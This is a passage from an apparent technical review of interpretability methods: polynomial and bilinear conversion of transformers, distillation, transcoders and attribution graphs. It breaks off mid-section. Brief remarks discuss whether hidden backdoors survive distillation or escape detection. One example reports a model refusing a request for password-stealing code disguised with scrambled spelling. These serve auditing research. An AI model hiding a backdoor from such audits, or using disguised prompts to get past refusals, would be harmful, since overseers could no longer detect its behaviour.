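Training each layer separately differs from training the whole student to match the teacher's hidden states. In a student trained as a whole, layer 5 receives the student's own slightly wrong activations and can learn to correct the errors of layers 1 to 4. This helps accuracy, but layer 5's weights then include corrections that the original layer 5 never makes. A layer trained separately receives only the teacher's activations, so it has no earlier errors to correct, but its own errors go uncorrected in the assembled network.

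Whatever the student is trained to match, the loss constrains it only on the training inputs. A student that starts from random weights is therefore unlikely to learn a backdoor from the teacher if the trigger never appears in those inputs.

### Starting from the closed-form polynomial

When the Gaussian assumption behind their closed-form fit is too restrictive, Belrose and Rigg recommend computing the closed-form polynomial, then improving it by gradient descent on samples from the distribution of interest.

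For a single layer this is a well-behaved problem. Let ψ(x) be a list of the constant 1, every input and every product of two inputs. A quadratic for one output is then w·ψ(x), where w holds the coefficients, and the loss is

L(w) = E[(w·ψ(x) − f(x))²] = wᵀMw − 2bᵀw + constant, with M = E[ψ(x)ψ(x)ᵀ] and b = E[f(x)ψ(x)]

For any w, wᵀMw is the average of (w·ψ(x))², which can't be negative, so the loss is convex. It may be flat in some directions, but it has no suboptimal local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. The loss is also convex if the polynomial produces a classifier's logits directly and the target is the teacher's probabilities, because L_KD is convex in the student's logits, which are linear in w.

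When data is limited, the starting point affects the trained polynomial even though the loss is convex. A quadratic in 768 inputs has 296,065 coefficients for each output. If the analyst has fewer tokens than that, some combinations of coefficients have no effect on the loss, and gradient descent leaves them at their starting values. Those values are derived from the network's weights if training starts from the closed-form polynomial, rather than being zero. However, training on real data lets the polynomial absorb correlations between inputs again.

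Belrose and Rigg used the hybrid only for their MNIST classifier, where they attribute the noise in their plots of the quadratic's error to gradient descent.

For a layer as wide as those of Llama 3 8B, the full list of coefficients is too long to be practical. An analyst would probably train the compact bilinear form D((Ux) ⊙ (Gx)) instead, but that problem is not convex. Suppose a single unit computes ugx² and the target is x². The weights u = g = 1 and u = g = −1 both fit the target exactly, but their midpoint, u = g = 0, does not, and a convex loss is never higher at a midpoint than at both ends. Stacking polynomial layers causes the same problem because the coefficients of one layer multiply those of the next. The solution that training finds can then depend on the starting point.

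### MPCFormer

The clearest worked case on pretrained transformers comes from Li, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *MPCFormer*. Their aim was private inference. In secure multi-party computation, a user and a model provider split every number into two random-looking shares and compute on the shares together, so that neither sees the other's data. Each multiplication requires a round of messages and each comparison requires seven. BERT-base, a 12-layer text model, took 59 seconds to run this way instead of less than one, and softmax and GELU accounted for 44 of them. Li and colleagues replaced both functions:

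GELU(z) → 0.125z² + 0.25z + 0.5

softmax(s)ᵢ → (sᵢ + c)² / Σⱼ (sⱼ + c)²

These are crude substitutes. If a unit's inputs follow a standard Gaussian, this quadratic explains about 42% of GELU's variance, compared with 98.2% for the least-squares quadratic. Swapping the last two coefficients of the substitute would raise its figure to 91%. The softmax substitute gives weights that add up to 1, but it gives a large weight to a score far below −c, where softmax would give almost none. The softmax substitute also still divides by a sum, so the attention layers do not become polynomial.

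The MLP layers become exactly quadratic, so an analyst could compute their interaction matrices directly, though Li and colleagues had no reason to.

Their student starts with a copy of all the teacher's weights. Training then has two stages, both using mean squared error (MSE):

Stage 1: MSE(Eₛ, Eₜ) + Σ_ℓ [MSE(Aₛ^ℓ, Aₜ^ℓ) + MSE(Hₛ^ℓ, Hₜ^ℓ)]

Stage 2: MSE(zₛ, zₜ)

E is the output of the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors. A^ℓ and H^ℓ are the attention matrices and hidden states at layer ℓ. For comparison, they also trained the converted model on the task's labels alone, from the same starting weights. The table gives accuracy on IMDb, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the average score on three GLUE tasks.

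| Functions replaced in BERT-base | IMDb, labels only | IMDb, distilled | GLUE tasks, labels only | GLUE tasks, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the teacher) | 94.1 | – | 73.1 | – |
| GELU | 87.5 | 94.0 | 43.0 | 72.6 |
| Softmax | 90.6 | 94.0 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Both | 87.3 | 93.9 | 40.8 | 68.4 |

The GELU row matters most to an analyst who wants quadratic MLP layers. Replacing GELU with a quadratic and training on labels alone severely lowers the GLUE scores, but distillation recovers nearly all of the drop. Replacing softmax lowers the scores much less before distillation.

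Across eight GLUE tasks, the teacher averaged 82.8. The student, with both functions replaced, averaged 60.9 when trained on labels alone and 80.3 with distillation. The remaining loss varied by task. On MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, the distilled student matched the teacher. On STS-B, a test of sentence similarity with 5,700 examples, it scored 80.3 against the teacher's 89.1. Distillation also worked for the 24-layer BERT-large, which reached 94.5% accuracy on IMDb, compared with 50.0%, no better than guessing, when trained on labels alone.

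Copying the teacher's weights helped most when data were scarce. Students that started from random weights and trained for ten times as many epochs matched those with copied weights on a task with 108,000 examples, but on the smaller STS-B dataset they scored 60.0, compared with 80.8 for students with copied weights.

These results show that quadratic MLP layers can support good performance in a pretrained transformer. They are weaker evidence that the students compute what their teachers do, because the scores measure each student against the correct answers, not against its teacher. Each student also handles only one task, while a general-purpose language model would have to match its teacher on far more varied text.

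Most later systems for private inference still involve some retraining. According to *Comet* (2025), SecFormer uses a more precise polynomial for GELU but still requires fine-tuning, whereas Puma's polynomials are precise enough that it needs no fine-tuning. Greater precision generally takes a higher degree, and the analyst would then lose the interaction matrix. *EncFormer* still distils BERT-base, and trains the parameters of its softmax and normalisation substitutes together with the weights.

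### How closely students follow their teachers

How closely a student must match its teacher depends on its purpose. A student used to audit its teacher has to resemble it. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* instead proposes distilling models into smaller bilinear ones for single tasks that demand high reliability. Such a student would replace the teacher, so it only has to be good at the task.

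Stanton and colleagues showed in 2021 that a student can be accurate without closely matching its teacher. They measured agreement, the share of test inputs on which teacher and student choose the same answer. Given enough data, a small network for handwritten digits agreed with its teacher over 99% of the time. A deeper network for photographs in 100 classes stayed below 80%, even though the student had the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle have copied it perfectly. With five networks combined as the teacher, the best agreement was 86%. A teacher often agreed nearly as well with students trained by a completely different teacher, so much of the agreement came from teacher and student both being right.

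The main obstacle was optimisation. In a simpler test, a student failed to match its teacher even on the training images, with 79% agreement after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the student converged to a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the teacher's initial weights did not help.

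This finding favours starting a polynomial student from the teacher's trained weights, but it doesn't carry over directly. The teacher's weights were a perfect solution for the student in that experiment, whereas in a polynomial student they compute a different function, and usually no perfect solution exists. For example, Li and colleagues' quadratic outputs 0.5 at z = 0, where GELU outputs 0. Fitting a quadratic to each unit by least squares would start the student much closer to the teacher, though this seems to be untested.

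### What happens to circuits

Recent studies have examined the internals of distilled language models, mainly DistilGPT-2. This model has 6 layers, while its teacher, GPT-2, has 12, and it was trained both to predict text and to match the teacher's output probabilities. None of the distilled models is polynomial, so these studies provide evidence about distillation but not about converting a network to polynomial form.

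Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared how a teacher model and its student continue a series of numbers scattered through a sentence. Several of the teacher's attention heads had clear counterparts in the student, but the student depended on them much more. Disabling the heads that detect numbers reduced the teacher's preference for the right answer by 33% and the student's by 88%. One of the student's MLP layers did the work of two in the teacher, and one of the teacher's heads had no counterpart in the student. In a pair of Llama models with 8 and 4 billion parameters, the student also depended more on individual components.

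They also propose an alignment score, which pairs each teacher component with the most similar student component and averages over the N pairs:

A = (1/N) Σ S · (1 − |Iₜ − Iₛ|)

S is the similarity of a pair's activity, and I is each component's influence on the task, scaled so that the most influential component in each model has a value of 1. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 score 0.94 on a version of the task that uses number words, although the student ranks the wrong answer above the right one and the teacher does the reverse. The score may be high because a pair with no influence in either model still contributes its full similarity, so many unimportant pairs can hide the failure of a few important ones.

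Some circuits disappear altogether during distillation. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, tested two well-studied circuits in GPT-2 and its distilled student, DistilGPT-2. In one task, the model reads that two people went somewhere and one of them gave something away, then has to name the recipient. GPT-2 is right 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. In the other task, the model completes a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Accuracy falls only from 94.0% to 87.3%, and a comparison head in the teacher's layer 9 has a close match in the student's layer 4. Haskins and Adams matched the same two heads in their number series, so the match appears robust.

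Similar attention patterns do not establish that a student head does the same job as a teacher head. In the recipient task, one student head's pattern had a correlation of 0.78 with that of a teacher head that picks out the right name, yet no student head picked out the name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also acknowledge that they have not traced the full chain of causes in the year task. They suggest that a circuit survives distillation if it fits into the student's fewer layers, but this remains a guess because they studied only two circuits in one pair of models. A polynomial student can keep all of the teacher's layers, so it need not lose circuits for lack of layers.

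A loss that targets the circuit directly does better. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into smaller ones on the box-tracking task that Prakash and colleagues studied. They paired heads that had similar effects on accuracy when disabled, then added a term for each pair:

L = L_task + λ Σ (1 − CKA(student head, teacher head))

CKA measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently two components treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. In the 1-billion-parameter student, training on the teacher's answers alone raised the average CKA of the paired heads only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.41. Matching whole attention layers raised it to 0.45, and matching the paired heads raised it to 0.71.

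The last of these losses rewards CKA directly, so the causal test is more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues measured how much each head affects the answer and correlated the rankings of paired heads in teacher and student. The correlation was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers alone and 0.55 after training with matched heads. Even the targeted loss therefore transferred only part of the mechanism. It also requires a known circuit, so an analyst looking for unknown behaviour would have to match every head and layer.

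### Distillation compared with fine-tuning in place

Gradually lowering β starts closest to the original, because the network has the original's weights and computes exactly the same function until β begins to fall. Li and colleagues also start from the original's weights but change the functions at once. A student with random weights starts with no relation to the original.

| Route | Starting point | Training target | Parts with a known counterpart in the original |
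|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering β | Original weights and functions | Text | Layers, heads and hidden units |
| MPCFormer | Original weights, new functions | Original's attention, hidden states and outputs | Layers, heads and hidden units |
| Closed form, then gradient descent | Polynomial computed from the weights | Each layer's output | Layers |
| New student | Random weights | Usually outputs only | None |

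A student is much easier to compare with its teacher when it starts from the teacher's weights, because the analyst can compare unit 12 with unit 12 and measure how much it has changed. Training may still have changed what the unit does, so the analyst has to test whether the two still correspond. In a randomly initialised student, unit 12 corresponds to no particular unit in the teacher, because reordering a layer's hidden units along with their weights doesn't change what the layer computes. The analyst then has to search for a match by similarity or effect, and the search can go wrong, as the recipient task shows.

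The two approaches can also be combined, since one sets the starting point for training and the other sets the training target. An analyst could lower β in a SwiGLU model while training it to match the original's hidden states and output probabilities instead of to predict the next word. The original's weights are already available, so the main extra computation is running both models on every training token. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment.

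## Replacement layers for tracing circuits in the original model

Fine-tuning and distillation both produce a second network that may compute its outputs differently from the original. Another approach leaves the original's weights unchanged and trains an interpretable replacement for each MLP layer. The analyst uses the replacements to form a hypothesis about how the original handles a prompt, then tests that hypothesis on the original.

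### Transcoders

The basic stand-in is the transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to study in detail. It has the form of an ordinary ReLU layer but is much wider:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

T(x) = Dz + c

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. Row i of E, the encoder vector eᵢ, determines how strongly feature i responds to the input. Column i of D, the decoder vector dᵢ, is what the feature adds to the output when it is active. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 features for every dimension of the model's hidden state, which comes to 24,576 for each layer of GPT-2 Small. They trained each transcoder on 60 million tokens of web text to minimise

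L = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the same squared error used to distil a layer into a polynomial. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer active features on each token but makes the fit worse.

Sparse autoencoders use almost the same loss as transcoders, but they reconstruct a vector from itself. An MLP layer's nonlinear units still lie between an autoencoder feature found before the layer and one found after it. A transcoder replaces those units.

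Transcoders and autoencoders are about equally accurate and readable. With a transcoder in layer 15 that had 44 active features per token, Pythia-410M had a loss of 3.35, compared with 3.36 for an autoencoder in the same layer with 48. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from each, without knowing which features came from which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's.

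### How to read connections between features

Later layers take their input from the transformer's running total of layer outputs. A feature i in an early layer with activation zᵢ adds zᵢdᵢ to this total, and a later feature j receives

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

from it directly. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights. The formula treats normalisation as multiplication by a constant, which Dunefsky and colleagues estimate from the activations. When the signal passes through an attention head, the head's output matrix goes between dᵢ and eⱼ, and the attention weight on that token multiplies the result. They take the attention weight from the original's run and do not try to explain it.

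Taking the dot product of eⱼ with each word's embedding shows which words directly excite a feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the fragments with the highest dot products were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature apparently responds to Polish and similar surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much such clues reveal by working out what a randomly chosen feature does without looking at any text. They traced its inputs to features for a semicolon, an opening bracket, surnames and years, and guessed that it responds to semicolons inside academic citations. The texts that most activate the feature confirmed this guess.

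Weights alone are less reliable in large models. Every pair of features has a dot product, even if the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. In their 18-layer research model, many of the largest connections to a feature that promotes names of games made no sense. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant share joined features that were never active together across about 150 million tokens. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removed much of the interference. However, the resulting connections no longer depend on the weights alone, and the method handles inhibition badly, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active with it.

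### Skip transcoders

With k active features, a transcoder can only respond to small changes in its input along k directions. The original layer usually responds along many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, remove this limit by adding a linear map of the input:

T(x) = D TopK(Ex + b) + Sx + c

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, which replaces the sparsity penalty. The matrix S starts at zero and is trained with the other parameters. The table shows how much the language model's loss increased when Paulo and colleagues inserted each kind of replacement layer.

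| Model | Active features per token | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

The skip transcoder did best every time. Its features scored higher for interpretability in automated tests than the autoencoder's in all five comparisons. The plain transcoder did worse with 64 active features than with 32, which is odd because more features should allow a better fit. Small differences between single training runs probably don't mean much here.

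A skip transcoder is in effect a linear approximation plus sparse features for what the linear part, S, misses. Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing S with a linear map calculated directly from the MLP layer, and Belrose and Rigg's closed-form fit now provides one. An analyst could also replace S with the closed-form quadratic and keep it fixed. The sparse features would then only need to represent what the quadratic misses, including the rarely active units that it flattens. This combination appears untested.

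### Cross-layer transcoders

Models often strengthen the same piece of information over several layers, and separate transcoders then learn a near-copy of the same feature in each. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path made up of seven Copenhagen features in a row. Their cross-layer transcoder merges such chains. Each feature takes its input at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one, so the predicted output of MLP layer ℓ is a sum over all the layers up to it:

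ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D^{k→ℓ} a^k

Here a^k holds the activations of the features at layer k. Their activation function is JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. A version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

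Errors of this size accumulate when the stand-ins run without the original. Each layer then receives inputs slightly different from those it was trained on, and adds its own errors to the next layer's inputs. This helps explain why the 18-layer stand-in agreed with the original on only half of the test prompts. The test was also hard, because it used only words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from the paper's own memory tasks, so the two figures are not comparable.

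Image models show a similar pattern. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier stays close to its normal accuracy when transcoders replace its last few MLP layers, but gets worse when they replace every layer for every part of the image. In *DifFRACT* (2026), transcoders replace all 32 MLP layers of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. The resulting images keep the original composition and object placement but differ in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

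### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues rebuild the stand-in for each prompt, so it does not need to work by itself. They run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the divisors used in each normalisation step, and the output y of every MLP layer at every token. They then replace the MLP layers with the cross-layer transcoder, hold the attention patterns and divisors at their recorded values, and add an error term y − ŷ to the transcoder's output ŷ for each layer. The resulting *local replacement model* reproduces every MLP output and the final prediction exactly on that prompt.

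With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's activation function. The input to feature t is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's words and the error terms. A source feature s contributes aₛw, where aₛ is its activation and w is the sum over all direct routes from s to t, including those through attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph. They usually prune it to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

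Ameisen and colleagues' graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has three main routes. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 excite a feature for that pair of digits, which excites a feature for sums ending in 5. The other two use the approximate size of the numbers, one more precisely than the other, and lead to an estimate of roughly 92. Combining this estimate with the last digit gives 95. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" feature in the original model, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. However, suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

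A local replacement model can match the original exactly on the prompt and still differ on nearby inputs. Suppose that a layer computes y = x² and its transcoder has one feature, 3·ReLU(x − 1). At x = 2, the layer outputs 4 and the transcoder outputs 3, so the error term is 1 and the local replacement model is 3·ReLU(x − 1) + 1, which also outputs 4. At x = 3, the original outputs 9 and the replacement 7, and at x = 0, the original outputs 0 and the replacement 1. Ameisen and colleagues compare their model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point. However, the error term guarantees only that the model matches the function's value at that point, while even a first-order Taylor approximation also matches its slope.

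### How much of the computation the features account for

The graph does not explain error terms, so their share of the influence measures how much the stand-in has missed. Researchers usually report two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the words of the prompt rather than to error terms. The completeness score, which is more lenient, is the average share of each node's inputs that do not come from error terms, with influential nodes weighted more heavily.

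*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 with 360 active features per token. Its replacement score is 0.04 higher than that of separate transcoders with the same number of active features. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reaches a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.8. Scores from different models and prompts are hard to compare. A replacement score around 0.6 means that roughly 40% of the influence on the output starts at an error term. This can happen even when almost all of the inputs to the important nodes are explained, because the small unexplained share at each step adds up along a path.

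Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weights models. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since published joint replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring these graphs.

### Agreement under perturbation

To test the graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how later features in the original model changed. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and measured effect was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs identify important connections, although some of the agreement is almost automatic. The experimenters hold attention fixed and change the model's activity along a feature's own decoder vectors, so the next feature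 in the graph will nearly always respond as predicted, and the informative cases are effects two or more steps away.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the original and the local replacement model and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40% of the squared size of the response. Most of that error comes from direction, since a cosine of 0.8 leaves an error of 1 − 0.8² = 36% even at the size that minimises the error. The responses moved further apart with every layer, and their sizes could become very different. They suspect that the fixed normalisation divisors caused this, because normalisation in the original model would have limited the sizes.

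Larger transcoders reconstructed the layers more accurately but were slightly less faithful in these tests, so low reconstruction error isn't a reliable guide to mechanistic faithfulness. The individual case studies look better than these averages, but the experimenters had some freedom in choosing the interventions. They usually changed several related features at once, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push a feature well below zero before the output changed.

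### Which features match the original layer

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) offer an explanation for the weak agreement. They examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features are near-copies of a single hidden unit in the original layer. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these copies make up 58% to 83% of all feature activity, depending on model size.

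They then compared Jacobians, the matrices of slopes that give a layer's response to small changes in its input. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the original layer's. The copied units alone also reached 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. Some of the mismatch is expected, because a transcoder with few active features responds along few directions. But that doesn't fully explain it, because keeping only the most active of the original layer's hidden units did at least as well as the transcoder in the late layers. The other features also tended to change when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

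Shabalin and Piotrowski tested an alternative to transcoders that keeps only the most active hidden units in each layer and passes their combined output through one trained linear map. This replacement predicted the original model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, although it reproduced the layers' outputs less accurately. Some of the variance that a transcoder explains evidently has little effect on what the model does. Transcoders did better on specific two-word phrases, where the selected feature's strongest example contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with almost never for hidden units.

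Their analysis also gives a bilinear reading of a SwiGLU layer without any retraining. A hidden unit multiplies u·x by Swish(g·x). When g·x is large, Swish hardly changes it, so the unit's output is approximately

(u·x)(g·x) = ¼((u + g)·x)² − ¼((u − g)·x)²

This is the identity behind the AND gate. The unit responds mainly to the direction u + g when u·x is positive, because the first square is then larger, and mainly to u − g when u·x is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each unit as two features, one for each sign of its output. The approximation only works where the gate is wide open, but a full conversion to bilinear form also has to reproduce the unit's output on inputs where the gate is shut.

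### What polynomial conversion offers instead

A transcoder still has an activation function, so, as with any ReLU layer, the analyst must run an input to find out which features are active. Sparsity keeps the list of active features short on any one prompt, but the list and the graph change from prompt to prompt. By contrast, the interaction matrix of a bilinear layer describes the layer's output for every input.

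The difference matters most for inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining a confident but false answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but an ordinary attribution graph contains only active features. The team found the circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". In an interaction matrix, inhibition appears as negative terms, whether or not any prompt has triggered it.

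Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they also leave out how the model computes those patterns. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the name comes from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that attention went there because the earlier name followed the word "Aunt". Converting only the MLP layers to polynomials would also leave the attention patterns unexplained.

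Replacement layers can also take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics card, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. With *CLT-Forge*, training a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned the similarly sized TinyLlama into bilinear form with 400 million tokens on a single, slower card.

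The main advantage of replacement layers is that they already work, at least partially, on models people use. They have been applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, while the largest language model with a published bilinear conversion has 1.1 billion parameters. Transcoder features are also easier to name than eigenvectors.

### Bilinear autoencoders

A few researchers have tried to make the stand-in itself polynomial. In the bilinear autoencoder of Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each feature is the product of two linear projections of the input:

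fⱼ = (lⱼ·x)(rⱼ·x)

The autoencoder reconstructs the table X of all products xᵢxₖ instead of x itself. In these terms it is linear. If B is the matrix with one row of product weights per feature, the features are f = BX and the reconstruction is BᵀBX. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, X has almost 17 million, so writing it out for every token would be impractical. Expanding the squared error avoids this:

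‖BᵀBX − X‖² = fᵀ(BBᵀ)f − 2fᵀf + ‖x‖⁴

The entry of BBᵀ for features i and j is (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ), so training only handles vectors of ordinary length. A penalty during training makes each feature strongly active on a few tokens and close to zero on the rest. The features have no threshold, so they remain exact quadratics after training.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) adds features that combine several squared projections. Each of these features has its own small interaction matrix, whose eigenvectors show the shape of the region where the feature is active. That region can be an ellipsoid, whereas an ordinary autoencoder feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. The combined features reduced reconstruction error in language models. One hand-picked feature from Qwen 3.5 is positive on "for instance" and "for example" and negative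 on "for" elsewhere. No feature can distinguish a direction from its opposite, because x and −x have the same table of products.

Bilinear autoencoders decompose a model's activations but do not replace any of its computation. They can show that a hidden state represents a year, but not how an MLP layer uses that year to predict a later one. Showing this would require a bilinear transcoder, trained to predict the layer's output from products of projections of its input. As of December 2026, no such transcoder appears to have been published.

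A bilinear transcoder would have many more connections to analyze than an ordinary one. In an ordinary transcoder, a later feature's input is a sum over earlier features, so each connection is a single number. A bilinear feature multiplies two such sums, so its input has a term for every pair of earlier features. With 100 active features, each later feature would have about 5,000 such pairs. However, the connections would no longer depend on which features are above a threshold.

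### Inputs unlike the training data

Pearce and colleagues derive both the interactions and the input features of a bilinear layer from its weights. They see this as an advantage over transcoders, because a replacement fitted to a dataset may fail on inputs unlike that dataset, and such inputs are often the ones that matter for safety. Ameisen and colleagues accept the basic point, writing that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function and go badly wrong on other data.

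They hope to reduce this risk by training on varied data and by making the transcoder match every layer's output, not just the final one, and they use perturbation tests to check the mechanisms they find. The error terms also show when the transcoder fits a prompt poorly. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing code, using scrambled spelling and capital letters, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words in the attribution graph were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Such a graph still shows the analyst that the replacement layers have failed, which a converted network running by itself would not.

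The warning is useful for a prompt the analyst already has. It helps much less with an undiscovered backdoor, because an error term exists only for an input that someone has run, and no one knows which input to try. The x² example also shows that a stand-in can have a small error term and still respond to changes differently from the original.

The objection also applies to polynomials, because a polynomial fitted to a trained ReLU or SwiGLU layer depends on an assumed distribution of inputs. Even in language models that were bilinear from the start, Pearce and colleagues needed data to identify the features. But an analyst who keeps the original model can calculate the error y − p(x) of a polynomial p at every layer and token, and so see where it is inaccurate on each prompt, as with a transcoder.

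## Converting attention, normalisation and deep stacks

A transformer whose MLP layers are all polynomials is still not a polynomial, because its attention and normalisation layers both divide. An attention head gives each pair of positions a score, sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d. The query qᵢ and the key kⱼ are linear functions of the hidden states at positions i and j, and d is their length. Softmax turns the scores for position i into weights that add up to 1:

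wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The head's output at position i is Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where the value vⱼ is another linear function of the hidden state at position j. The head's computation is polynomial except for the exponentials and the division in the softmax.

LayerNorm, the normalisation step in GPT-2, rescales each hidden state x by the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its entries:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

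RMSNorm, which Llama models use, divides by the root mean square of the entries without first subtracting the mean. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that neighbouring layers can absorb everything in this formula except the division. The division also makes the parts of the network hard to separate, because a component that makes x longer shrinks what every other component contributes to the next layer.

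### Pointwise attention

The first fully polynomial transformer came from cryptography. Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues (2023), in *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption*, wanted to run language models on encrypted text. They found it hard to approximate softmax and LayerNorm directly, partly because each depends on a whole vector and not on a single number. They therefore replaced softmax with an activation function σ that acts on each score separately:

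Attention(Q, K, V) = (1/√L) σ(QKᵀ/√d) V

L is the length of the text, and Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. The attention weights no longer add up to 1, and the factor 1/√L partly makes up for this. Without any such factor, the model's weights exploded early in training.

Training was also unstable when σ was a polynomial from the start, so Zimerman and colleagues trained their language models from scratch with ReLU as σ and converted them afterwards.

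Normalisation was harder to convert. Engineers working with encrypted data often use batch normalisation, which divides by a constant after training, but language models that combined it with pointwise attention failed to learn. Zimerman and colleagues therefore had to keep LayerNorm and approximate 1/√v, where v is the variance of a hidden state's entries. In their trained transformers, v ranged from 1 to 10⁹. Over that range, 1/√v falls from 1 to about 0.00003, and nearly all of the fall occurs at the low end, so a polynomial of moderate degree cannot approximate it accurately.

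Their remedy, range minimisation, is a period of extra training that narrows the range before anyone fits a polynomial to it. The loss gains a penalty for large inputs to the activation functions and another for large variances:

L = L_task + α L_range + β Σ_ℓ max(v_ℓ)

The maximum is over the examples in a batch, and the sum is over the normalisation layers. In the run they plot, this extra training reduced the largest variance from 3,300 to 300 and narrowed the range of inputs to the activation functions from 70 to 20. They then replaced each remaining non-polynomial function with a polynomial. The table gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text after each stage.

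| Model | 6 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 18.98 | 16.89 |
| Pointwise attention | 19.07 | 16.98 |
| After range minimisation | 19.15 | 17.15 |
| After polynomial substitution | 19.89 | 18.91 |

Changing the attention and narrowing the ranges had little effect on perplexity. At least 80% of the perplexity gap came from the final step of substituting polynomials, so Zimerman and colleagues expect more accurate polynomials to close most of it.

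This method is only partly post-hoc. The last two stages start from a trained network, but that network must already have pointwise attention, which no widely used language model has. The "ordinary transformer" in the table was trained separately, so the small gap between the first two rows shows that pointwise attention can learn the task, but not that one model can be converted into the other.

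### Polynomial versions of pretrained models

A year later, a largely overlapping group at IBM found a way to start from an existing model. Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024), in *PowerSoftmax*, keep softmax's division but replace its exponential with a power:

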